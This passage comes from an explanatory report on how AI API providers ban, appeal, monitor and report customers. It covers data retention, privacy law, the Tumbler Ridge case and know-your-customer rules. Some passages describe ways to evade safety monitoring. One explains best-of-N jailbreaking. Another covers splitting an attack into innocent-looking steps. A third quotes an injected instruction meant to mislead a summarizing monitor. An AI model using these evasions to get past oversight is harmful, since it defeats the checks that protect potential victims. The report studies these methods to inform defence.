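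Belo's Patricio Molina complained publicly on 17 April 2026, and the company regained access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina said the suspension was apparently a false positive. If so, the human review mentioned in the notice failed to catch it. Reviewers will miss such errors if they only confirm that the software raised many flags.

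Another case from the same month shows how a ban on a company's staff can affect its API account. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed post by an anonymous user, alpinisme, describes an agricultural technology company where about 70 people woke up to suspension emails. Each email looked like notice of a personal ban, so alpinisme at first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had set off an alarm.

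The company's API keys kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for them. But the API account's administrators had used the banned email addresses, so none of them could see its usage or charges. They presumably couldn't have revoked a stolen key either. A company can reduce this risk by giving its API account an administrator who doesn't use the chatbot under the same address.

A ban on the API account itself would hurt a business like the travel company more, because all 50,000 travellers would lose the app at once. Its engineers could switch to another provider only if they had already tested their prompts on that provider's model. If a suspension would cost the company $50,000 and it expects one every five years, a tested backup would be worth up to $10,000 a year, or more if it also helped during ordinary outages. A backup for staff is harder to arrange because their skills and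 conversation histories stay with the first provider.

### How an appeal runs

To appeal a ban, an Anthropic user must log in to the Claude website with the banned account and fill in a form. The company's Safeguards team then looks into the reason for the ban. Users can normally export their data in the meantime, though the violation may limit what they can export. Anthropic sets no deadline for an answer and warns that replies are currently slower than normal.

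OpenAI includes the reason and a link to the appeal form in its notice. A customer who has received two notices, such as one about a suspension and one about a closure, has to use the link for the decision they are disputing. OpenAI asks for the user ID, the organisation ID and why the customer believes the decision was wrong. It sends people who suspect their account was broken into, or who want a refund during a temporary suspension, to ordinary support instead. It doesn't give a deadline.

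This procedure works only if the user receives the notice. In early November 2026, many OpenAI users reported that their accounts had disappeared without an email. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, found that complaints came mostly from people who had resold free API credit, shared accounts or turned Codex subscriptions into an unofficial API. OpenAI may have been right to close many of these accounts. Other users said they had only used their own account in ordinary ways. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified, and OpenAI had issued no public statement when 机器之心 wrote.

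Customers also can't tell whether a person decided their appeal. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl, a subscriber of more than three years, said that every appeal had brought only an automated reply. Madbaron believed the same had happened to them, but OpenAI said a team had reviewed their case. If each reply stated whether a person had made the decision, it would settle such disputes.

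The known cases vary widely in how long they took:

| Case | Who lost access | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fault of 5 June | An unknown number of users | Up to about 17 hours, by OpenAI's account |
| Belo | More than 60 employees | 15 hours, after a public complaint |
| Noah's Google account | One developer | Less than a day, after a viral post |
| Researcher banned by OpenAI for "Cyber Abuse" | One security researcher | 11 days |
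| Agricultural technology company | About 70 employees | No answer after a day and a half |
| Antigravity suspension | One user | Still suspended a month or so later |

The security researcher had been doing reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from the finished product. According to 机器之心, OpenAI apologised and said it had never prohibited this. These cases are public because someone complained or a company admitted a fault, so they don't show how long a typical appeal takes. The two fastest individual recoveries both followed widely shared complaints, but Anthropic and Google might have corrected those mistakes anyway.

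### Reasons, human review and deadlines

Providers have the same reasons to be vague in ban notices as they do when questioning a suspected distiller. An operator with hundreds of banned accounts can also use appeals to probe the system, by trying different stories to see which one works. If most banned accounts belong to such operators, most explanations would help them rather than customers banned by mistake.

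But a provider can name the rule without revealing the evidence. If a notice reads "We believe your company is controlled from an unsupported region", an honest customer learns which document to send, and a dishonest one learns little that isn't already in the published rules. The provider could also say whether the problem is what the customer asked, how the account was used, or who the customer appears to be. Belo received none of this information. A provider can disclose less when it suspects an organised network and more when the customer is an established company with a verified identity.

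Having people review every appeal would cost much less than having them review every ban, which may be unaffordable. At 20 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026 would have required about 130 full-time reviewers. Software could first reject the obviously fraudulent appeals, though it would also reject some honest ones. The reviewer should consider evidence that the first decision didn't use, such as the customer's explanation, and should not be the person who confirmed the ban.

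A deadline for deciding appeals would help innocent customers because their losses grow every day. It could also let a provider suspend accounts sooner, because wrongful suspensions would cost less. Under the earlier decision rule, a provider trying to prevent $20,000 of harm needs to be 71 percent certain if a wrongful suspension costs $50,000, but only 33 percent certain if it costs $10,000. However, a reviewer who runs out of time may simply reject the appeal, and at OpenAI a final rejection can't be reopened. A provider could avoid this by restoring limited access when the deadline passes, unless the suspected harm is grave. It could also give paying organisations priority, since one decision may affect dozens of employees and thousands of end users, but individuals would then wait longer.

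### What the EU Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to explain to users why they were suspended for illegal content or content that breaks the service's terms. The explanation must be clear and specific, and it must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule in question, any use of automated tools and the ways to contest the decision. Companies do not have to send one when the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

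Online platforms, which also spread their users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small. They must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide complaints by software alone. They must handle complaints in a timely manner, but the Act sets no deadline. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body.

These duties probably cover little of what an API customer buys. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies the Act only to "some aspects" of Claude.ai, the company's consumer website and app, and doesn't mention the API. This is the company's interpretation rather than a court's, but it is plausible for an ordinary API request, since the provider returns the answer to one customer and publishes nothing. It is less clear when a customer stores files with the provider for repeated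 use, because storage defines a hosting service.

Even where the Act applies, its duty to give reasons concerns suspensions over content, so it may not help someone a provider excludes because of their nationality or their company's owners. For most API customers, the right to an explanation therefore depends on their contract. A customer that runs a public platform in Europe could have to give its users a specific reason for removing their content when the provider has given it only a vague one.

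## What providers store and read, and the customer's privacy

A provider needs stored records to investigate a customer or reconsider a ban. But any copy of a customer's text can leak, as happened to players of AI Dungeon.

### What providers keep by default

OpenAI logs most API use for abuse monitoring, and the logs may include prompts and answers as well as classifier results. Microsoft stores text for human review only after its software finds signs of abuse, and may then store only a sample. Its privacy page gives no storage period, but Singh (2025) told a customer on Microsoft's forum that the limit was 30 days (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API set the period at 55 days.

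Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except for its strongest models, but also calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting. When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for those models, it told customers without zero data retention (ZDR) that nothing would change for them, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic was therefore probably already keeping their conversations for about that long.

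| Provider | Kept for abuse monitoring | Who may read it, and when | Longer storage | How to avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, answers and classifier results, up to 30 days | Not stated for ordinary logs | If the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm | OpenAI must approve ZDR or modified monitoring |
| Anthropic | Prompts and answers, 30 days at the standard setting | For the strongest models, a few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Up to 2 years for flagged sessions | ZDR through the sales team, with limits for the strongest models |
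| Google (Gemini API, 2025 terms) | Prompts, context and answers, 55 days | Authorised employees, to assess flagged content | No separate period given | On Google Cloud, by requesting an exemption |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Samples of suspicious traffic, up to 30 days | Authorised employees, after a flag or a suspicious pattern | No separate period given | Managed customers can apply for modified monitoring |

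Microsoft gives the most detail about reviewer access. A reviewer looks up individual requests by ID from a secured workstation, after a team manager approves the access. A customer with modified monitoring can check in its Azure settings that content logging is off. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation from its strongest models, and the reviewer can't alter the log. Such a log deters snooping only if someone checks it, so it helps that eligible customers can get audit logs of their own.

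ZDR also doesn't prevent all storage. Anthropic still keeps flagged sessions for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse for human review. Some functions can't work without storage. If the travel company uploads its travellers' itineraries through Anthropic's file service, they stay there until the company deletes them or they reach an expiry date it set. Anthropic doesn't block such functions for ZDR customers, so a programmer can give up the protection with one line of code.

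### Special rules for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule also applies to customers who buy the models through a cloud company. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

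It is less clear who gets the data when the customer uses Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic says the retained data stays with the cloud company. But AWS makes certain models, such as Fable 5, available only to customers who choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which allows AWS to keep data and share it with model makers as they require. Because the setting permits sharing whether or not any takes place, a hospital's lawyers would want written confirmation of who receives the data.

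In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also said its retention rule could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors kept offering zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering ZDR, and Anthropic partly relented in September.

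CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for all six models. Anthropic had offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for Fable, but not Mythos, and only for internal business applications. The travel company's public app would not normally qualify, although Anthropic can let some products built on Claude offer ZDR to business customers.

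OpenAI has no equivalent rule for a whole class of models, but it can withdraw ZDR for a particular customer and model after written notice. It has two replacements for ZDR. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and nobody at OpenAI reads it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Because OpenAI gives written notice first, a customer who is misusing the model knows when to stop.

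### What zero data retention costs the reviewer

A provider that deletes each exchange has to judge it immediately, so it can miss signs of an attack that are spread across conversations. For example, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told Axios that a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Defenders ask such questions every day, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

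Suppose a customer asks six questions of this kind, and each is three times as common among misusers as among innocent customers. In the earlier example, the odds that a given customer was a misuser were 1 to 4,999. One question raises them to 3 to 4,999, or 0.06 percent. If the questions are independent, all six multiply the odds by 3⁶ = 729, which raises the probability to about 13 percent. That would justify a closer look, but a system that judges each question separately never gets past 0.06 percent. (The questions aren't really independent, since a security firm might ask all six in an afternoon, so the true probability is lower.)

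A provider that has kept the scores can do this multiplication without the text, and Anthropic does keep its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers. But saved scores cover only what the classifier was built to detect. When investigators discover a new kind of attack, they can search 30 days of stored text for earlier cases. If the provider kept only scores, they have to wait for the next case, and they can't check whether an old score was wrong.

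Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason to keep text, but classifier scores weaken that argument. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But most of the attempts should trigger a classifier, so a count of flags would reveal the attack. Anthropic's other example, state-sponsored espionage, is a stronger reason to keep text, because every step may look harmless on its own.

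Metadata can reveal some kinds of misuse without any text or scores:

| Misuse | What metadata can show | What only the text can show |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | New addresses, models and hours | What the thief did with it |
| Distillation through many accounts | Shared cards, synchronised timing | Whether the prompts collect training data |
| Resale | Many unrelated places and schedules under one key | What the final users wanted |
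| One question about a nerve agent | Nothing | The question |
| Attack split into innocent steps | Perhaps an agent's speed | How the steps fit together |
| Fake dating profiles | A popular chat app | The false identities |

A customer's earlier requests can also show that a suspicious request is legitimate. A penetration tester's history, for example, may include the client's permission and the agreed limits of the test. A classifier that receives only the latest request lacks this context, so ZDR may lead to more wrongly blocked requests as well as more missed attacks. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for customers who have turned off human review. If its software finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of a suspension.

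### Leaving the records with the customer

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic designed systems that keep a history but store it with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which began reaching API customers on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's guide, explains the steps. When a classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must leave it there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is. Its software can examine related records together, and its staff receive only the type and severity of any risk the software finds.

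The customer still has to trust that the software passes on nothing else. The customer also has to protect a new store of sensitive text, which a court could order it to produce. To appeal, it may have to show OpenAI the conversations that the system kept private.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, developed with more than 100 organisations. Automated monitoring looks for patterns over a rolling period, and the alerts go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to review the alerts. If the travel company received ten false alerts a day and each took 20 minutes to review, an employee would spend more than three hours a day on them.

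This arrangement works well when the customer is a bank and the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch them and knows its own staff. But if the customer is the culprit, it works badly, because a company planning an attack would receive the alert about its own plan. Anthropic says its staff don't need to review the alerts, so it has to rely on automated enforcement and on having chosen honest customers. That risk is harder to take with an unknown customer who gave only an email address and a card number.

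### The consent problem in European law

Suppose a traveller asks the travel app for a kosher hotel near a cancer clinic. The request may reveal the traveller's religion and health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process such "special categories" of data only on narrow grounds.

Javadi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a provider that monitors its customers would probably be a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. It would then need its own legal ground for using the data, and they thought the only one likely to be available was explicit consent from the people the data is about. But the provider can't find out which requests contain sensitive data without processing them, and it can't ask those people for consent because it doesn't know who they are. Javadi and colleagues suggested that providers might have to treat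 large amounts of data as sensitive just in case.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly strict view in a 2023 case about Meta. It held that if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

Providers deal with the problem largely through contracts. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, which means it handles the data on the customer's behalf. The travel company is then the controller and must find a legal ground and inform its travellers. It can at least ask them for consent when they sign up. But the GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller, and catching customers who break the provider's rules looks like the provider's own purpose. A provider could reply that monitoring helps keep the service secure, which the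 customer also wants. No court appears to have settled the question for AI APIs.

European rules have still shaped the products. OpenAI offers storage in Europe only to customers with ZDR, modified monitoring or one of its two special kinds of retention. Microsoft uses human reviewers located in the European Economic Area for models deployed there.

Javadi and colleagues noted that a law requiring monitoring could remove the need for consent, because the GDPR accepts substantial public interest as a ground if the law protects people's rights. They also warned that a provider that looks for illegal content could lose its legal protection as a mere host, and might prefer to "play dumb". The Digital Services Act has since reduced this worry, because a company that checks voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose the protection for that reason alone. However, the Act may not cover ordinary API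 requests.

### Summaries, clusters and coded names

A provider can also let software read the text and show its staff only the results. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024):

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, so the traveller's request might become "asks for a hotel near a hospital".
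2. Software converts the summaries into vectors and groups the similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information.
5. Staff browse the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in several languages, whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can map common uses, but little evidence that it can map rare ones. In the earlier example, misusers were 0.02 percent of customers, so Clio could miss all of them and still be 94 percent accurate.

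The fourth step also hides a lone attacker, for the same reason it protects a lone patient. Clio is more useful against coordinated misuse. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

A business customer, unlike an individual user, can send enough requests to form a large group on its own. If a drug company sends 100,000 requests about an unreleased medicine, the group's title alone could reveal the secret. The system therefore has to count customers as well as conversations. Anthropic's main study used consumer conversations, but the company also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations. It limited those results to authorised staff and excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention.

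The summaries that an analyst may read before opening any prompts can also expose secrets, since even a summary without names can reveal a planned merger. Summaries can also be wrong, and someone misusing the model can try to mislead the summarizer with an instruction such as "describe this conversation as homework". An analyst should therefore not clear a serious case or ban anyone based on a summary alone.

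Hashing identifiers gives customers only limited privacy. A plain hash always turns the same email address into the same code, so anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. If the hash is a simple one, an ordinary graphics card could test a billion addresses in about a second. Two apps that hash an address in the same way also produce the same code, so the provider could link a person's plans on a travel app to their questions on a therapy app.

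A customer can prevent both by mixing a secret key into the hash. The provider then sees a stable code for each user that is meaningless outside that app, but it can no longer recognise a banned user who moves to another app. Even with a secret key, the provider can build a profile of one person's requests, and those requests may identify the person. Microsoft, for example, can use the codes that customers send to calculate an abuse score for each user, and it tells customers not to put sensitive personal data in the field that holds the code.

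### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's best-known investigation of 2025 did not involve reading customer content, according to the company. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The case mainly concerned storage rather than a language model, but Microsoft faced the same problem of how to investigate a customer without reading its data.

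Microsoft hired an outside law firm and examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The records showed that Israel's defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry.

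Billing records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files are phone calls or payroll records. The Guardian learned what the files contained from its sources. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, and acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. A provider can therefore confirm a good lead without reading customers' files, but Microsoft might never have found this lead by itself.

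The customer also had plenty of time to move the recordings, since 50 days passed between the article and the decision. According to the Guardian, the unit moved them elsewhere within days of the first report. Microsoft could stop further use of its services, but it couldn't retrieve the data.

### When a court stops the deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what its models produced.

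The order covered most ChatGPT users, and API customers without ZDR. It didn't affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had stored none of their answers. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The company said it kept the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days. At 20,000 requests a day, OpenAI would have held 600,000 of the travel company's requests at a time under its usual 30-day limit. By the end of September it would have held about 3.3 million, more than five times as many, because it would have kept 166 days of requests: the 30 days before the order and everything since. If the company's privacy notice had promised travellers deletion after 30 days, that promise would have become false without the company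 doing anything.

The publishers didn't get to read all this. In a later dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. Removing them is a serious safeguard, though an unusual story can still make a person recognisable. The order also showed lawyers and doctors that a promise to delete text after 30 days is weaker than a promise not to store it, because a court can suspend deletion but can't make a provider produce text it never stored.

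### ID scans and faces

Identity checks create another store of sensitive data. Persona holds the ID scans and selfies for Anthropic, which doesn't copy them. As the controller of this data, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps it, but doesn't give the retention period on its help page. Anthropic promises there to use the data only to confirm who someone is, but it also allows Persona to use the data to improve fraud prevention, which a customer could reasonably regard as a second purpose.

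A face is harder to change than a password after a leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside company that handled its customer support. Some users had supplied the IDs to prove their age. Using a specialist firm keeps the images out of the provider's own systems, but the firm then holds images from many companies' customers, which makes it a more attractive target.

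A provider could reduce the danger by deleting the images and keeping only the result of the check, its date and a code made from the document number. It should use a secret key to make the code, because otherwise anyone could test all one billion possible nine-digit passport numbers as quickly as the email addresses. The provider could still notice a second account opened with the same passport. But it couldn't look at the photograph again if a customer appealed, so it might keep the images until the deadline for appeals.

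### How much monitoring is justified

The people misuse would harm never agreed to the customer's privacy terms. When an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the patients' records are at stake as well as the privacy of the attacker's prompts. Monitoring can also help an innocent customer by revealing that their key was stolen. As models become more capable, a single missed attack can do more damage. Storing encrypted text for thirty days, and opening it only if it is flagged, is a modest loss of privacy that is worth accepting if it stops one attack.

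The case for less monitoring is strongest for people whose work depends on secrecy. Lutkus (2026) warned such professionals about Fable's retention rule in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. A lawyer who shares a client's confession with an outside company may endanger the confidentiality the client is owed. A journalist's prompts can identify a source, and a government could demand the logs. A security researcher's prompts may describe an unfixed flaw, so a thief who obtained the logs would learn how to carry out new attacks.

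The usual reassurance that people read only flagged content is weakest for these same customers, who need it most, because their work is more likely to be flagged. Defence lawyers discuss crimes, toxicologists discuss poisons, and security researchers write attack code. At the rate of false flags used earlier, a law firm as busy as the travel company would have about ten requests a day flagged by mistake. If Anthropic kept each for two years, it would eventually hold about 7,300 of the exchanges that a reviewer is most likely to open. A firm with sensitive cases would probably have a higher rate of false flags.

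Medical customers have more freedom to let providers store data than this argument suggests. Under American health-privacy rules, a hospital may let a provider store patient data if the provider signs a contract to protect it. Anthropic tells customers with such a contract that they don't also need zero data retention (ZDR). A hospital's main questions are who can read the data and how well the provider protects it. Flagged content remains an exception even under such a contract.

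The benefit of storing text depends on the customer as well as the model. A provider learns much more from the history of an anonymous account that uses its most powerful model than from the work of a known law firm on an older one. For the firm, checks at the time of each request may be enough. The new systems for large companies sensibly take roughly this approach.

Zero data retention (ZDR) favours customers who can negotiate. A bank can get it through the provider's sales team, keep its own logs and hire people to review alerts. A freelance journalist with equally sensitive material usually gets the default terms. A provider could narrow this gap by offering ZDR on its less dangerous models to anyone who passes an identity check, though journalists would then have to identify themselves to the provider to keep their sources' names out of its logs.

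## Reporting customers to authorities, and proposals to make checks compulsory

A ban ends a customer's access to one provider's models but doesn't stop what the customer was planning. The provider may know that someone is planning a crime, or that a victim hasn't noticed an attack. It can keep this to itself or tell the police, a government agency, other providers or the likely victims.

Providers are right not to report most bans to the authorities, since the police can do little about spam or a fraudulently claimed free credit. Anthropic banned 11.4 million consumer and API accounts in the first half of 2026. If it had reported one in a hundred of them, the authorities would have received about 630 reports a day.

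The likely victim of a customer's misuse can often act fastest. If a customer's AI agent has stolen a hospital's passwords, the hospital can change them within the hour, and a mistaken warning would do little harm. A mistaken report to the police can send armed officers to an innocent person's home, but only the police can search a house or take away a gun.

An API provider often can't name the person it is worried about. Suppose a traveller uses the travel company's app to ask how to poison a relative. The provider has the company's name and perhaps a safety identifier for the user, so the police would have to ask the company who the user is. For the same reason, the provider should usually tell the company as well as the police, unless the company itself is under suspicion.

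American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. Providers decide whether to report most other crimes. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications services may voluntarily disclose to the government, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Whether the act covers AI models is unsettled. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it suspects a crime, including a future one, that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty, like the act's others, may not cover an ordinary API request.

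### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known case of a provider deciding not to report a user involved ChatGPT, not the API. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers then considered banning the account and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

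Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide.

What happened inside OpenAI in 2025 is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued on 21 September, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

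The remedy depends on whether executives overruled staff who recommended a referral. If they did, detection and review had worked, and the company should take such decisions away from people who also manage its reputation. If they did not, the problem is more likely the standard that the reviewers applied.

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes that standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had correctly predicted it might have concluded in June that it was not imminent.

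The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to them. An identity check on every account might have linked the two accounts, but OpenAI would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for identity documents.

O'Leary's letter, sent sixteen days after the shooting, described looser criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI may refer a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

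O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", so OpenAI had started to revise its criteria before the shooting, apparently without reopening the June case. A provider that lowers its threshold should review the cases it closed under the old one. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI for such a review in March, covering every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon later said OpenAI would apply the new standards retroactively. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

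Looser criteria lead to more needless referrals. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 50 accounts to the police, including one attacker's. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including four attackers'. That is 650 more referrals for each additional attacker identified. If the police spent a day on every referral, each additional attacker would take about three years of one officer's working time, which would be worthwhile if it prevented a school shooting. But 649 of every 650 additional people referred would receive police attention needlessly, and the police might visit the attacker and find no grounds to act. Some troubled people would also stop talking to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

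Geist argued for more transparency rather than wider reporting to the police. Published counts of referrals, and of how many the police found useful, would at least replace the invented numbers above. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy, pointed out that age limits on chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation in February, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. A court may act first, because British Columbia has asked for damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations.

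### Telling other providers

A banned customer can open an account with a competitor the same day. Providers can make this harder by sharing indicators, such as codes made from payment cards, network addresses or the opening lines of a repeated prompt. Sharing can also expose an attacker who splits an operation between several providers. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

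Sharing bans between providers can spread mistakes. Suppose four providers serve the same 500,000 innocent customers, and each wrongly bans one in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, about 2,000 customers lose access to one provider, and almost nobody loses access to all four. If each provider automatically copies the others' bans, all 2,000 are shut out of all four.

The payments industry has a list of this kind. When a card processor drops a merchant for reasons such as fraud, it adds the merchant to Mastercard's MATCH list for five years. Other processors consult the list and often refuse the merchant, and normally only the processor that made the entry can remove it. A similar list shared by AI providers would be especially harsh on customers of a provider whose support staff can't reopen a final decision.

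Providers can avoid much of this harm by sharing the evidence behind a ban instead of the decision to ban. A provider that receives a suspicious card code would look for it in its own records and ban the customer only if it found misuse there. Shared entries should expire, and a provider that overturns a ban should tell everyone who received the indicator. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in half a year, so corrections would need to be automatic.

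Competition law imposes another limit. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That description fits stolen cards and attackers' network addresses fairly well, but not a list of companies suspected of training rival models, because an agreement among competitors to refuse those companies service could be an illegal boycott. Such an agreement could cut a start-up off from all its suppliers at once because the firms it hoped to compete with suspected it.

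### Compulsory checks on buyers of computing power

Many proposals for compulsory KYC apply to companies that rent out chips rather than companies that sell access to a model. Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) would require cloud companies to identify customers who buy more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. The threshold would change with the technology so that it applied only to developers of the most advanced models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies protect the models and data on their machines, keep records, verify what customers claim about their work, and enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

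A reporting threshold can work well for training because few customers come near it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a customer would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach it, and a cloud company would almost certainly notice use on that scale.

The same threshold does not help identify a dangerous API customer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the travel company's 20 million tokens a day take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, it would take the company about 68,000 years to reach 10²⁶. A question about a nerve agent uses almost no computing power, so only the seller of model access is in a position to catch it.

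In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department appears never to have issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, one of the orders behind the proposal.

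The department has since introduced customer checks through its controls on chip exports. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for certain chip sales to China, including that the buyer use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

Another rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau responsible, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A data centre now has to know who owns its customers' parent companies. Anthropic needs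 similar information to apply its own ownership rule, but it can decide how thoroughly to check because it wrote that rule.

### Bills on model access

In December 2026, no general US law required model providers to verify their customers. The bills Congress has been considering concern foreign distillers of AI models, voluntary guidance and reports from developers.

| Measure | Who would have to act | What it provides | Status |
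|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity proposal (2024) | Sellers of computing power | Checks on foreign customers, reports on some training | Apparently never final |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Companies supplying or running data centres | Licences where the computing power serves certain foreign-owned firms | In force |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | State and Commerce departments | Public list of distillers, possible sanctions | Approved in committee, April 2026 |
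| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary guidance against distillation | Announced October 2026 |
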